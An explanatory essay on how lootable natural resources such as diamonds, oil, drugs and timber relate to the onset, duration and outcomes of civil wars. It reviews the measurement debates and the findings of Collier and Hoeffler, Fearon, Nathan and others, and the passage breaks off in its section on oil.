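# Lootable natural resources and the duration and success of civil wars

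## What lootable resources are and how a war's length and success are measured

Lootable natural resources are raw materials that a small armed group can extract or seize, and sell, with little capital or skill. Diamonds in river gravel are the standard example, and coca is another. Many rebel movements have relied on such goods for money, including UNITA in Angola and the Revolutionary United Front in Sierra Leone (diamonds), the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia (timber) and the FARC in Colombia (cocaine). Collier and Hoeffler (2012), in *High-value natural resources, development, and conflict*, date the statistical study of the subject to their own 1998 paper. Economists and political scientists have argued ever since over how resource wealth affects civil wars, including whether it starts them, how long it prolongs them and which side it helps to win.

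*Why Do Some Civil Wars Last So Much Longer than Others?* (Fearon, 2004) and several later studies report that civil wars are unusually long when rebels fund themselves from natural resources. This is puzzling because resource income should make rebels stronger, and stronger rebels fight shorter wars. Money buys weapons and pays recruits, and diamonds helped UNITA grow so large that more than 90,000 former fighters entered the demobilisation programme when it disbanded. *It Takes Two* (Cunningham, Gleditsch and Salehyan, 2009) compared 404 pairings of a government with a rebel group since 1945 and found that fighting ended sooner where the rebels could match or outgun the army, since such rebels tend to win or extract concessions. *Rebel Natural Resource Exploitation and Conflict Duration* (Conrad, Greene and colleagues, 2019) argues that the two findings conflict only if "strength" means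 a single thing.

Both findings also rest on decisions about what counts as a war and when it has stopped.

### Counting wars by counting deaths

Small and Singer of the Correlates of War project gave the classic definition of civil war in 1982: military action inside a state's own territory, with the national government taking part and both sides resisting effectively. A threshold of deaths, typically 1,000, separates civil war from smaller-scale violence. Sambanis (2004), in *What Is Civil War?*, compared the rules of about a dozen research projects and found no agreement on how to apply that threshold. When he ran the same statistical model on twelve versions of the data, the results differed more for the continuation of wars than for their onset, which is a problem for research on how long wars last.

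Most recent work on duration uses conflict lists from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP). The *UCDP/PRIO Armed Conflict Dataset Codebook* (Pettersson 2026) sets the threshold for an armed conflict at 25 battle deaths in a calendar year and for a war at 1,000. Cunningham and colleagues and Conrad and colleagues use the lower threshold but still call the conflicts civil wars. Fearon's definition is stricter than this threshold, requiring at least 1,000 deaths over the whole conflict, an average of at least 100 a year, and at least 100 deaths on each side.

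These choices change the measured length of particular wars. Sambanis imagines a conflict that kills 600 people in its first year, almost nobody for three years, and then 600 again. Under a threshold of 1,000 cumulative deaths, this is one civil war that lasted five years, whereas under an annual threshold it is two separate outbreaks, both too small to count as wars. Datasets also differ on real cases. Singer and Small list two civil wars in Cambodia between 1970 and 1991, while an early version of the Uppsala list has four war starts there between 1967 and 1989. An averaging rule like Fearon's includes a conflict with 1,000 deaths over ten years but excludes one with 900 deaths over nine, even though both average 100 deaths a year.

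A war's start date can be hard to fix when a conflict must cause 25 battle deaths in a calendar year to count as active. A conflict that kills 30 people between June and September counts as active that year, but the same 30 deaths spread from November to February may count in neither year. In Eritrea, the first battle deaths came in September 1961, but the toll did not reach 25 in a single year until 1964, so an analyst can date the start of the war to either year. Somalia's war is even harder to date. Fearon notes that it could begin in 1981 with small raids, in 1988 when the government razed the town of Hargeisa, or in 1991 when the government fell and the victors turned on each other.

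End dates matter more here. Under UCDP's rules, a conflict episode ends when an active year is followed by one with fewer than 25 battle deaths. Kreutz's *UCDP Conflict Termination Dataset Codebook* (2021) lists possible reasons for such a drop: a successful army offensive, a turn to nonviolent methods, exploratory talks, a reorganisation, or a fight with other rebels. A conflict coded as ended may therefore not be fully over. The coders ended the Algerian group GIA's war in 2003 because of low activity, but the group carried out occasional attacks in 2004 and 2005. By 2010 its remaining members had joined another group that was still fighting. Cunningham and colleagues soften the rule by treating renewed violence as part of the same conflict unless it follows at least two calendar years of quiet.

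Fearon counted a war as over only after a military victory, a wholesale demobilisation, or a truce or peace agreement followed by at least two years of peace. If a rebel band withdrew to its mines and stopped attacking soldiers, its war would therefore be over under UCDP's rule but not under Fearon's. If resource income encourages rebels to do this, the two rules will differ most on when resource-funded wars ended.

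### Endings, and what rebels would call success

Onset is the start of a civil war, duration is its length, and outcome is how it ends. A cause can affect one of these without affecting the others. For instance, the debate over whether greed or grievance drives rebellion is about onset, and settling it would not let anyone predict how long a war will last.

Most researchers sort outcomes into four kinds. Rebels win when they oust the government or comprehensively defeat it. The government wins when it eliminates the rebels or forces them to capitulate. In a settlement, the parties sign an agreement on the issue they fought over (Kreutz puts ceasefires, which leave that issue open, in a separate category). Other wars end without a clear result when deaths fall below the threshold. This is the most common ending. Cunningham and colleagues counted 288 endings, excluding coups and colonial wars.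 Of these, 111 (39 per cent) had no clear result, 69 (24 per cent) ended in a formal agreement, 62 (22 per cent) in government victory and 46 (16 per cent) in rebel victory, the least common outcome.

A war's length and outcome are also correlated for reasons that may be unrelated to money. Balcells and Kalyvas (2014), in *Does Warfare Matter?*, found that irregular wars, in which guerrillas avoid open battle, last longest and tend to end in government victory, while rebels win more often in conventional wars. If resource-funded groups mostly fight as guerrillas, some of the apparent effect of resources could be due to guerrilla warfare.

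Rebel groups' own ideas of success do not fit neatly into the four categories. UCDP sorts conflicts by whether the parties dispute the central government or territory. On that basis, success means taking the capital in the first case and winning secession or autonomy in the second. Rebels of either kind may settle for a share of power. But Pettersson cautions that people's reasons for fighting cannot be inferred from the stated dispute, and some rebels seem to want an income. During the negotiations that led to Sierra Leone's 1999 peace agreement, the rebel leader Foday Sankoh refused a post equivalent to vice-president until the offer included the chairmanship of the board that controlled diamond mining. The FARC began as a radical rural movement but, in Collier and Hoeffler's judgement, had become predominantly a drug-trafficking operation.

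For a group like that, the goal may be to survive with a steady income, which is not one of the four outcomes. If a band holds a valley and lives well off it for twenty years, the data show a long war, or a fade-out if the band stops fighting. Cunningham and colleagues concede that rebels whom the government leaves in control of outlying territory may be quite satisfied with low activity. The rate of rebel victory is therefore a poor measure of whether rebellion is profitable, though it is still the right measure of whether resources help rebels take power.

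### Lootability, and three ways to measure resources

Lootability depends on how people get a resource out of the ground and to a buyer. Alluvial diamond fields are worked by thousands of individual diggers who cannot defend themselves and need a market, so a few armed men can tax them. Timber suits rebels for similar reasons. Deep-mined diamonds need heavy equipment and oil needs a large company, so neither counts as lootable. Rebels can still use oil to finance a war, for example by threatening to sabotage a pipeline or kidnapping staff for ransom. The ELN in Colombia earned millions of dollars a year from oil companies in return for not attacking them. The related category of contraband covers goods that rebels sell outside legal trade, chiefly gemstones, narcotics and timber.

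Researchers measure resources at three levels, and the levels can give different answers about the same war.

The coarsest measures of resources cover a whole country. Collier and Hoeffler use raw-material exports as a share of national income. This figure is easy to find for most countries, but it doesn't distinguish a diamond field held by rebels from a plantation next to the capital.

In *Geography, Rebel Capability, and the Duration of Civil Conflict*, Buhaug, Gates and Lujala (2009) used a closer measure, recording whether the area of fighting itself contained resources such as gemstones or oil. This measure excludes plantations, but it doesn't show whether the rebels ever sold any gemstones.

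The most detailed measures look at rebel income. Fearon read the secondary literature on 128 civil wars and marked 17 in which rebels relied heavily on producing or trafficking contraband, giving each war a single code for its whole length. Conrad and colleagues used a later dataset that covers many more goods, including cocoa and coffee, and codes each pairing of rebels and government year by year. A group counts only if the sources show that it earned money directly from a resource and that the money contributed meaningfully to the rebellion. Rebels met that test in 47 per cent of the yearly observations from 1990 onwards.

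Measuring rebel income fits the theories closely, since they are about income, but a war's length can itself affect how much rebels earn. Cruder measures based on geology largely avoid this problem because the deposits existed before the war. Fearon raises the possibility that any rebel group that avoids destruction for long enough will eventually move into drug trafficking. Long wars would then produce contraband income, and a correlation between the two would be weak evidence of which caused the other.

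### The hazard of ending

An average length is a clumsy way to compare wars, because some of them have not finished. Researchers work instead with the hazard of ending, which is the chance that a war ends in a given year, given that it has lasted until then. To calculate it, divide the number of wars that end in a year by the number still going when that year began. Take an invented set of 100 wars:

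| Year of the war | Still going at the start | End during the year | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 80 | 16 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 60 | 12 | 0.20 |

After two years 64 wars were still going on, but only 60 enter the third row, because the other four began late and their records stop at two years. Statisticians call such wars censored. The calculation includes them for the years in which they were observed, then drops them without counting them as endings. If the analyst had treated those four as finished, the hazard in year two would have been 20/80, or 0.25, and wars would have looked shorter than they are. With a constant hazard of 0.20 the average war lasts five years, and with 0.10 it lasts ten.

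Correcting for unfinished wars substantially raises estimates of how long wars last. Of Fearon's 128 wars, 25 were unfinished when his data stopped in 1999, including the six longest. Counting unfinished wars as if they ended in 1999 gives a median length of 5.5 years and a mean of 8.8. When Fearon fitted a curve that allows for this censoring, the estimates rose to 7.1 and 11.1 years. Ten of his 17 contraband wars were unfinished, so any figure for how long such wars last is partly an extrapolation.

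To find out what shifts the hazard, both Cunningham and colleagues and Conrad and colleagues use the Cox model:

$$h_i(t) = h_0(t)\,e^{\beta x_i}$$

Here $h_0(t)$ is the baseline hazard in year $t$, and $x_i$ measures a trait of war $i$. For example, $x_i$ could be 1 if the rebels sell resources and 0 if they do not. The coefficient $\beta$ determines how much the trait multiplies the hazard. A $\beta$ of −0.69 halves the hazard, and a positive $\beta$ makes wars end sooner. The model assumes that the multiplier is the same in the first year of a war as in the twentieth.

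A hazard of this kind combines all the ways a war can end. If resource income lowers it, the reason could be fewer government victories, fewer rebel victories or fewer agreements. Separating these explanations requires a model that estimates the probability of each outcome. Cunningham and colleagues estimated such a model and found that governments are most likely to win early in a war. In a war with typical characteristics, a fade-out becomes more likely than a government victory after about 50 days. Beyond three years, government victory, rebel victory and agreement all have similarly low probabilities.

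### Power to target and power to resist

The same study divides rebel strength into power to target, which is a group's ability to hurt or defeat the government's forces, and power to resist, which is its ability to survive and evade government attack. The study's example of a group with much more power to resist than power to target is the FARC, which could not capture significant cities but which the Colombian army could not root out of its rural core. Such a war can drag on with neither side close to winning, because the government has little reason to make concessions to rebels who cannot threaten it, and rebels who feel safe have little reason to give up.

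Cunningham and colleagues measured power to target by rating each group's central command and its capacity to mobilise fighters, procure arms and win battles. They measured power to resist by control of territory. The two are almost uncorrelated in their data (the coefficients between territorial control and mobilisation, arms procurement and fighting capacity all lie between −0.06 and 0.08), and they have opposite associations with war length. The hazard of a war ending was about three times as high where rebels were stronger than the government as where they were weaker, but nearly 40 per cent lower where rebels held territory than where they did not.

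Conrad and colleagues propose to resolve the puzzle by looking at how resource money helps rebels. If it mainly helps them hide, bribe their way across borders and replace their losses, it adds to their power to resist, and wars should last longer. If it bought them a superior army, it would shorten the war.

The evidence supports one half of the distinction better than the other. Conrad and colleagues confirmed, for 195 conflicts between 1990 and 2009, that wars end sooner when rebels are good at procuring arms, though they took their ratings from the same data on rebel groups. They found no significant relationship between territorial control and length. Territorial control may be a poor measure of the power to resist, since rebels can also shelter in a neighbouring country. Fearon also observed that it is hard to measure the balance between guerrillas and a state independently of how the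 war turned out. A group that took the capital within a year will look strong to anyone who rates it afterwards, so hindsight in the ratings may explain some of the link between strong rebels and short wars.

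## Does resource wealth start civil wars? Greed, grievance and opportunity

In 2000, the economists Paul Collier and Anke Hoeffler posted a paper on a World Bank website reporting that civil wars are more likely to start in countries that depend heavily on raw-material exports. In *Primary Commodity Exports and Civil War*, Fearon (2005) writes that this may be the most widely reported result of any statistical study of civil conflict. Collier told the *New York Times* that diamonds were "the guerrilla's best friend" and that economic opportunities were far more likely than grievances to cause civil wars. Both the finding and Collier's interpretation of it were soon disputed.

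### The Collier and Hoeffler model

In the published version, *Greed and grievance in civil war*, Collier and Hoeffler (2004) listed 79 civil wars among 161 countries from 1960 to 1999, each with at least 1,000 combat deaths a year and at least 5 per cent of the deaths on each side. They divided the forty years into five-year periods and tried to predict in which countries and periods a war would begin. They left out periods when a war was already under way, unless a new one started. They measured most of the predictors in the first year of the period or over the five years before it, to limit the effect a war could have on its own supposed causes.

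Their measure of resources was the value of primary commodity exports (such as food, fuels and metals) as a share of GDP. A simple comparison of averages gives the theory no help. Exports averaged 14.9 per cent of GDP in the periods when a war broke out and 16.9 per cent in the peaceful ones. But the war cases clustered around the middle, whereas peaceful countries tended to export either very little or a great deal. Collier and Hoeffler therefore fitted a curve, using a logit regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no event:

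$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = 18.9\,s - 29.4\,s^2 + \text{(other variables)}$$

Here $p$ is the probability that a war starts within five years and $s$ is the export share. The first term dominates when $s$ is small and the squared term when $s$ is large, so the risk rises and then falls. With the other variables at their means, the model gives these risks (the last row is a calculation from the published coefficients):

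| Primary commodity exports, share of GDP | Risk of a war starting within five years |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1% |
| 16% (the mean) | 11.5% |
| 32% (near the peak) | 22% |
| 50% | 10% |

Collier and Hoeffler argue that exports give rebels something to extort. But where resources are extremely abundant, as in Saudi Arabia, the government may be rich enough to make rebellion militarily hopeless.

The 22 per cent figure applies to an unusually large country. Risk rises with population in the model, and the mean population in the data is 30.5 million, although about two-thirds of the observations come from countries with 12.2 million people or fewer. When Fearon ran a close variant of the model with the other variables at their medians, the risk still rose tenfold, but only from 1.1 per cent for a country near the bottom of the export range to 11 per cent for one near the top.

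The risk of war was also lower where more boys attended secondary school, where incomes were higher and where the economy had been growing. It was about 32 per cent immediately after a previous civil war and fell by roughly one percentage point for each year of peace. Collier and Hoeffler argue that all of these factors affect the cost of rebellion, because poor young men give up little income by enlisting and a recent war leaves behind weapons and experienced organisers. As evidence that forgone income matters to soldiers, they cite the Russian Civil War, in which the desertion rate among peasant recruits was ten times higher in summer, when they had a harvest to bring in, than in winter.

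Their measures of grievance predicted war poorly by comparison. They tested ethnic and religious diversity, ethnic polarisation, political rights, and inequality of income and of land. Political rights predicted war only when the economic variables were left out of the model. The exception was ethnic dominance, which they define as the largest ethnic group making up between 45 and 90 per cent of the population. It nearly doubled the risk of war. In a model that combined both sets of variables, removing the grievance measures did not significantly worsen the fit ($p = 0.165$), but removing the economic ones did ($p < 0.001$).

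### From greed to feasibility

The word "greed" came from an economic theory in which rebellion is an industry that earns profits from looting. The economist Herschel Grossman wrote that insurgents in such a model are indistinguishable from bandits or pirates. Since greed is common everywhere, the theory explains where wars occur by where there is loot. Collier took a strong version of this position in 2000, writing that rebellion was unrelated to objective grievance and that the feasibility of predation caused it (Nathan 2005, *‘The Frightful Inadequacy of Most of the Statistics’*).

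By 2004 Collier and Hoeffler had weakened the claim, accepting that their statistics could not reveal motives. A gang that fights for profit and a movement that fights for a cause both need money, recruits and somewhere to hide, so the same countries will be at risk in either case. They concluded that their evidence "does not therefore imply that rebels are necessarily criminals", and replaced greed with "opportunity" as the explanation. In *Beyond Greed and Grievance* (2009), Collier, Hoeffler and Dominic Rohner went further and proposed the idea of feasibility, which holds that rebellion will occur wherever it can be funded and can survive, whatever its motive.

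The shift from greed to feasibility weakens the original claim more than the similar statistics suggest. In the greed theory, rebels fight for control of commodity exports, whereas in the feasibility theory, exports help fund a war that might be about anything. The feasibility theory is easier to believe, but it does not predict what rebels will do with the money or when they will be willing to stop fighting.

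### What the grievance measures could not capture

Laurie Nathan, a researcher on peacemaking in Africa, objected that Collier and Hoeffler had tried to discover rebels' motives without studying any rebels. Much of his criticism concerns their proxies, the quantities they measured in place of things that can't be measured directly. For example, they argued that ethnic hatred can occur only in diverse societies, so they measured diversity instead. But a country can be diverse without discrimination, and discrimination is what would give people a reason to rebel.

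National averages can also hide local grievances. Nathan cites a study by Halvard Buhaug and Päivi Lujala in which as many as 40 per cent of 252 armed conflicts covered less than a tenth of the country where they took place. If a government underfunds one province, people there may have good reason to revolt even if inequality in the country as a whole is not unusual. A finding that national inequality does not predict war is therefore weak evidence that such local grievances do not cause it.

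Repression can push people to revolt, but it can also crush revolts before they grow. The two effects could cancel out, leaving no correlation between repression and civil war. Nathan prefers the finding of Håvard Hegre and colleagues that regimes mixing some openness with some repression face more civil war than firm democracies or harsh autocracies. Collier and Hoeffler looked for such a non-linear effect and found none. So Nathan has a good reason to distrust their null result, but he has not shown that repression matters in their data.

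The economic variables are also ambiguous. Low income makes recruits cheaper to hire, but it also gives them a grievance. Collier and Hoeffler reply that if people were revolting against poverty, inequality should also have an effect, and they found none. That reply depends on the same national inequality figures that Nathan criticises. He also reports Christopher Cramer's complaint that the meaning of the proxies changed between papers. Income inequality stood for the government's potential defence spending in one paper and for grievance in another, while commodity dependence stood first for motive and later for opportunity. If a variable can be reinterpreted without any change in the data, the data are not the basis for the interpretation.

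Nathan also objects to inferring motive from correlation. He agrees that rebels extort money from resource producers, but rebels motivated by grievance need money too. States at war also raise taxes, and nobody concludes that taxation caused the war. He is especially critical of Collier's account of the Eritrean People's Liberation Front, which defeated a much larger Ethiopian army in 1991. Collier attributed the movement's cohesion to indoctrination courses that taught its members a sense of injustice. Nathan replies that the injustice was real, because the Ethiopian regime had carried out mass killings and forced removals.

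I think the tax analogy proves less than Nathan wants. If many countries contain groups angry enough to fight but only a few of those groups can pay for a war, money would explain which countries have wars, even if every rebel joined out of anger. Collier and Hoeffler's argument works if serious grievances are that widespread. Their data cannot establish this, because the measures of grievance are too crude to show where it is severe.

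Nathan's last complaint is about the quality of the data. Roughly 40 per cent of the wars in the sample took place in Africa, where economic data are often poor or missing. He cites an estimate that, for at least two-thirds of countries, the standard international income data have margins of error of around 20 to 40 per cent. The death threshold also affects the results. Hegre found a link between commodity exports and civil war when he counted conflicts with 1,000 deaths a year, but not when he lowered the threshold to 25. Nathan suggests that resource dependence may make conflicts deadlier without making them more likely to break out.

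### Fearon's re-analysis

James Fearon reanalyzed Collier and Hoeffler's data, first reproducing their result and then changing one feature of the analysis at a time.

The main change was to use single years instead of five-year periods. The dataset recorded when each war began, so there was no strong reason to ask whether a war started in Kenya between 1980 and 1984 rather than in 1980 alone. Export figures were available only every five years, so Fearon interpolated the years between. This is fairly safe because three-quarters of the variation in the export share is between countries rather than over time.

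The change also brought back missing wars. Standard regression software discards any observation that lacks a value for one of the variables, and this had removed 26 of the 78 war starts in the five-year analysis. All but two of them lacked data on earlier economic growth. With annual observations most of these wars returned, and the evidence for an effect of exports faded:

| Analysis | War starts included | Probability of a result this strong by chance |
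|---|---|---|
| Five-year periods, original variables | 52 | less than 0.001 |
| Single years, same variables | 69 | 0.08 |
| Single years, without three weak control variables | 73 | 0.19 |
| Same, with the logarithm of exports in place of the curve | 73 | 0.30 |

The three weak controls were social diversity, ethnic dominance and the geographic spread of the population. None of them clearly predicted war in the annual data, but the export result was stronger when the model included them. The results for income, population, growth and years of peace were much more robust to the same changes.

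To separate the effect of the missing wars from that of the five-year grouping, Fearon also kept the five-year format and used multiple imputation, which fills each gap in the data with several plausible values and carries the uncertainty through to the final estimate. The estimated effect of exports fell by half. Moving from a low exporter to a high one now raised the risk from 2.3 to 7.4 per cent, compared with 1.1 to 11 per cent before. The effect was still statistically significant, so the lost data and the five-year grouping each explain part of the original result.

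When Fearon let the data determine the shape of the curve, the risk of civil war rose until exports reached about 20 or 25 per cent of GDP and then stayed roughly flat. Very few countries export more than half of their GDP, so the estimates above that level are extremely uncertain. The decline in risk that Collier and Hoeffler attributed to rich governments crushing rebels may not exist.

Collier and Hoeffler's result also survived a test that compares each country only with itself at other times, which rules out many explanations based on permanent features such as geography. The result failed that test in Fearon's annual data. Brunnschweiler and Bulte (2009), in *Natural Resources and Violent Conflict*, doubt that annual data are better at picking up slow processes that lead to war. This may justify using longer periods, but it does not justify leaving out a third of the wars.

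For the question of lootable resources, what the export measure covers matters even more than the statistics. It includes coffee, wheat, timber products, copper and oil. It leaves out diamonds and other gems, which trade statistics classify as manufactures, and it cannot include illegal drugs. The study that made diamonds famous as the guerrilla's best friend therefore did not count them in its resource variable. The variable mainly recorded cash crops and oil, and Fearon argues that rebels almost never control the national system of production or distribution needed to make large profits from either. Rebels can still tax farmers or threaten a pipeline, but a government can usually tax the same exports far more easily.

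Fearon thinks better funding for rebels probably makes civil war more likely, but he argues that commodity exports are a bad measure of that funding.

### Weak states and the value of the prize

When Fearon added fuel exports to the annual model and dropped the weakest controls, fuel exports predicted war ($p = 0.03$) but commodity exports in general did not. The two measures have a correlation of 0.79, so oil may explain some of the original commodity result.

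In *Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War* (2003), James Fearon and David Laitin found that primary commodity exports had no independent effect on whether civil wars started, even though they used the same export measure as Collier and Hoeffler and a fairly similar list of wars. But countries that earned more than a third of their export revenue from fuel had about twice the annual risk of a civil war starting as other countries at the same income.

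Fearon and Laitin agree with Collier and Hoeffler that poor countries have more civil wars, but they attribute this to weak governments rather than to the low price of recruits. A poor state usually has few officials and poor policing outside the main towns, so a small band of rebels can survive there. A government without oil has to collect taxes, which requires officials and records across its territory, and these also help it find rebels. A government with oil can collect its revenue from a handful of wells without building this administration. If it does, its administration will be weaker than those of other countries with similar incomes.

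Oil may also make winning more valuable, because whoever captures the capital, or breaks away with the oil-producing region, gets a large income without having to build a tax system. Neither mechanism requires rebels to earn anything from oil before they win. Fearon adds that rebels rarely seem to raise money in advance by selling rights to oil they hope to capture. Michael Ross found that such sales provided a rebellion's start-up money in just one of thirteen wars.

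To support the argument that oil exporters tend to have weak states, Fearon used investors' ratings of how likely 115 governments were to break their contracts. Oil exporters scored worse than other countries with the same income. Once he accounted for fuel, other commodity exports made no significant difference. The ratings are indirect evidence, because they measure how governments treat foreign companies and reveal little about whether they can police a remote valley. An oil field is also unusually tempting to expropriate because its owner cannot move it, so even a competent government might earn a bad rating.

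### Does conflict create resource dependence?

Violence could itself raise a country's dependence on resources, which is measured as the ratio of resource exports to GDP, yet all of these studies treat dependence as something that comes before war. For example, a hypothetical country with $2 billion of mineral exports and a GDP of $10 billion has a dependence of 20 per cent. If growing unrest drives factories abroad and GDP falls to $8 billion, while the mines cannot move and export as much as before, dependence rises to 25 per cent. Measuring dependence a few years before the war does not fully solve the problem, because low-level violence may already have been deterring investors for years.

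Brunnschweiler and Bulte tried to separate how resource dependence affects war from how war affects dependence. They used data from 1960 to 2004, again in five-year periods. First they predicted each country's dependence and income from factors that they argued do not themselves cause war: latitude, the share of land in the tropics, distance to the coast or a navigable river, openness to trade, a presidential system of government, and the value of natural resources per person. Then they checked whether these predicted values, which should exclude the influence of violence, were related to the onset of war.

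They began with ordinary regressions, which reproduced the familiar correlation between resource dependence and civil war. The correlation disappeared in the two-stage regressions. The first stage also showed that longer periods of peace were associated with lower dependence and higher income, as one would expect if conflict makes countries dependent on resources.

Brunnschweiler and Bulte also separated dependence on resources from abundance. A country rich in resources, such as Norway with its oil, can have other industries as well, while a poor country with modest resources may export nothing else. They measured abundance with World Bank estimates of the future income from a country's minerals, farmland, pasture and forests. Countries with more abundant resources tended to have higher incomes, and countries with higher incomes tended to have less war. They concluded that there is no general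 resource curse that causes conflict.

Brunnschweiler and Bulte's work shows that the original correlation cannot be taken as proof that resource dependence causes war. I find their claim that resource wealth makes war less likely less convincing. The supposed benefit is tiny: an increase of one standard deviation in resource wealth lowers the risk of war from 7.1 to 6.9 per cent. The estimates of wealth date from 1994 and 2000, although the wars go back to 1960. Unrest could easily affect openness to trade, even though that variable passed the statistical checks. Some of their key results also lost significance when they compared each country only with itself over time. Their work reveals little about lootable goods in particular, since its measure of wealth combines oil fields and pasture in one total.

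Unlike Fearon and Laitin, they found no special danger from oil either. Some of the factors they used to predict dependence failed the validity checks in these oil regressions, but the main results stayed the same after they removed the suspect ones.

### Where the resources lie

If resources matter because of who lives near them, a country's total resource wealth may be the wrong measure. Brunnschweiler and Bulte cite research by Lujala in which onshore oil affected the onset of conflict and offshore oil did not. A pure weak-state theory does not easily explain this difference, because offshore oil brings a government as much revenue as onshore oil and should leave it with as little reason to build an administration. But rebels can reach a pipeline on land, and a region can hope to secede with the wells on its territory.

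*Resource Concentration and Civil Wars* (2015), by Massimo Morelli and Dominic Rohner, argues that war is more likely where resources are concentrated in the home region of an ethnic group that is itself geographically concentrated. Such a group could realistically secede and keep the revenue. Grievance also plays a part, since people who watch the income from their land flow to a distant capital have a reason to resent the government as well as a financial motive to fight.

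Oil discoveries offer a better test of cause than export figures because nobody can choose exactly when a search will succeed, but the results conflict. Yu-Hsiang Lei and Guy Michaels, in *Do Giant Oilfield Discoveries Fuel Internal Armed Conflicts?* (2014), found more internal conflict after giant discoveries. Anca Cotet and Kevin Tsui, in *Oil and Conflict* (2013), found that the link between oil wealth and civil war onset disappeared when they compared each country with itself over time.

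There is limited evidence that diamonds, the most studied lootable resource, start civil wars. Fearon reports that Lujala, Nils Petter Gleditsch and Elisabeth Gilmore found little sign that diamond deposits raise the risk of civil war in general, though alluvial diamonds may raise the risk of ethnic war. Macartan Humphreys found a strong link between diamond production and the onset of civil war, but doubted that rebel finance was the reason.

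Ross reviewed fourteen statistical studies in *What Do We Know about Natural Resources and Civil War?* (2004). As Nathan summarises it, oil increased the risk of conflict, especially separatist conflict, while legal farm products had no evident effect. Gemstones and drugs did not make wars more likely to start, but tended to make them longer. Later work on reverse causation and discoveries has made the oil finding less certain, and has not produced comparable evidence that lootable goods start wars.

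### Onset is a poor guide to duration

Unlike Ross, who contrasts starting and lengthening wars, Collier and Hoeffler argued in 1998 that whatever determined a war's length would also determine the risk of its starting. Their first paper, which covered 98 countries and used only four explanatory variables, studied how long wars lasted. They assumed that rebels lose money while they fight and hope to be repaid by victory, so a bigger prize would justify a longer war.

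Collier and Hoeffler withdrew both ideas in 2004. They wrote that rebel groups often more than cover their costs during the fighting, so they don't need to win to be repaid. They also cited their newer research with Måns Söderbom as showing that the start and the duration of civil wars are "radically different processes".

Fearon argues that evidence about what starts wars is not directly relevant to shortening one already under way. He thinks it is common sense to try to cut off the diamond income of a rebel group that depends on it, whether or not diamonds make wars more likely to begin.

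## How diamonds, oil, drugs and timber become rebel income

A government that wants to cut off a rebel group's income first has to know who pays the rebels, and where. In Sierra Leone, the Revolutionary United Front (RUF) forced civilians to dig and sift river gravel for diamonds. Its couriers carried the stones into Liberia, where Charles Taylor, a rebel leader who became president in 1997, supplied arms and ammunition in return. An international court convicted Taylor in 2012 of aiding the RUF's crimes. The RUF controlled the mining and relied on Liberia for the rest of the trade, but other rebel groups have made money without extracting resources themselves.

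### Four ways to earn from a resource

Rebels earn income most directly by extracting a resource themselves, forcing other people to extract it, or seizing a stockpile. The group keeps the whole sale price but has to guard the site, feed the workers and find someone honest to sell the goods. Diamonds are easy to pocket, so a leader who cannot supervise the pits may receive only a fraction of what is dug there.

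In extortion, rebels leave production to others and take a share of the income by force or threat. Examples include rebel "taxes" on diggers or farmers and payments from oil companies that want their pipelines left alone. Rebels who extort have a reason to keep production going. Suppose a mining area sells $10 million of ore a year and production costs $7 million, leaving a profit of $3 million. If the rebels demand $2 million, the producers will probably stay, but a demand for $4 million would make them lose money and leave.

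Smuggling groups earn money by secretly transporting goods or by protecting those who do. They need guides, border officials who take bribes, and a buyer on the other side, but they do not need to control the mine. Their income is irregular and hard to interrupt. PRI's *Rebel alliance part I* (2022) describes research on how natural disasters affect income from extortion and smuggling. A disaster can halt production, and it brings soldiers and relief workers into areas that the government rarely enters. Groups that live on extortion can then lose their only steady source of money, whereas smugglers cope better. Extortion and smuggling may also affect the length of a war differently.

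Rebels can also sell booty futures, which are rights to resources they have not yet captured. For example, a company might pay now for a mining concession that will be valid only if the rebels take power or seize the mine. If the concession would be worth $100 million after a rebel victory, and the company thinks the rebels have a one in five chance of winning, it should pay no more than $20 million, and less if it has to wait years. Rebels need no territory to raise money this way, but they do need a buyer who thinks they might win, so a group that can survive but is unlikely to win can raise little.

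### Diamonds

A kilogram of rough diamonds, or 5,000 carats, fits in a coat pocket and is worth $1 million at $200 a carat, a reasonable round price for good West African stones. Diamonds keep indefinitely, and once a dealer has mixed several parcels, it is very hard to tell where each stone came from.

These advantages apply to all diamonds, but rebels can exploit only some deposits easily. Primary diamonds sit in pipes of kimberlite, a volcanic rock. Miners often have to crush a tonne or more of it to get a single carat. That takes heavy machinery, a power supply and engineers, which a company will pay for only if it expects many years of production. The mine is also compact enough to fence and guard. If rebels captured it, the staff would probably flee and the machinery would stop.

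Secondary, or alluvial, diamonds come from eroded pipes. Over millions of years, rivers carried the stones away and scattered them through gravel across large areas. A digger can mine them with a shovel, a sieve and water. Nobody can fence off hundreds of kilometres of riverbed, so neither the government nor the rebels can easily keep others out.

If ease of extraction matters, alluvial (secondary) diamonds should be associated with civil war and kimberlite (primary) diamonds should not. Testing this properly requires knowing the location and type of the deposits, so Gilmore, Gleditsch and colleagues (2005) compiled a worldwide dataset in *Conflict Diamonds*. Lujala, Gleditsch and Gilmore (2005) then compared the two types in *A Diamond Curse?*. In a simple comparison, diamonds were strongly associated with the onset of civil war, especially secondary diamonds. With controls for the usual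 other causes, secondary diamonds raised the risk of onset only for ethnic wars. They were also associated with a higher incidence of war, meaning the chance that a country has a war in progress, particularly in ethnically divided countries. Primary diamonds lowered both the risk of onset and the incidence of ethnic war.

This is roughly what the lootability argument predicts, but the result depends on how diamond production is measured. Michael Ross used the value of production instead of a yes-or-no record and got nearly the opposite pattern. He found that primary diamonds were associated with the onset of several types of conflict, while secondary diamonds were associated only with separatist conflict.

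The apparent protective effect of primary diamonds could also be reverse causation, since investors avoid deep mines in countries that look close to war. People can dig for diamonds in rivers without being confident that peace will last.

Estimates of what rebels earned are also rough. In 2000 a United Nations panel put the RUF's diamond trade at between $25 million and $125 million a year. The range is wide because nobody kept reliable production records. Trade statistics were little help, since Liberia appeared to export far more diamonds than its deposits could yield, and traders also passed off stones from other countries as Liberian.

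A government can send troops to retake diamond fields, but holding them is expensive. The other approach is to target buyers. Since 2003, governments in the Kimberley Process, an international certification scheme, have agreed to trade rough diamonds only with certificates stating that the stones did not fund rebels. The scheme is weakest at the start of the supply chain, because an export official who receives a parcel from a dealer usually can't tell whether some of the stones came from a rebel pit.

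### Oil

At $70 a barrel, $1 million of crude oil weighs nearly 2,000 tonnes and fills about 70 road tankers. Running an oilfield at full output takes engineers, spare parts, storage tanks and usually a pipeline to a port. The seller then has to find a refinery that will accept oil without clear legal title.

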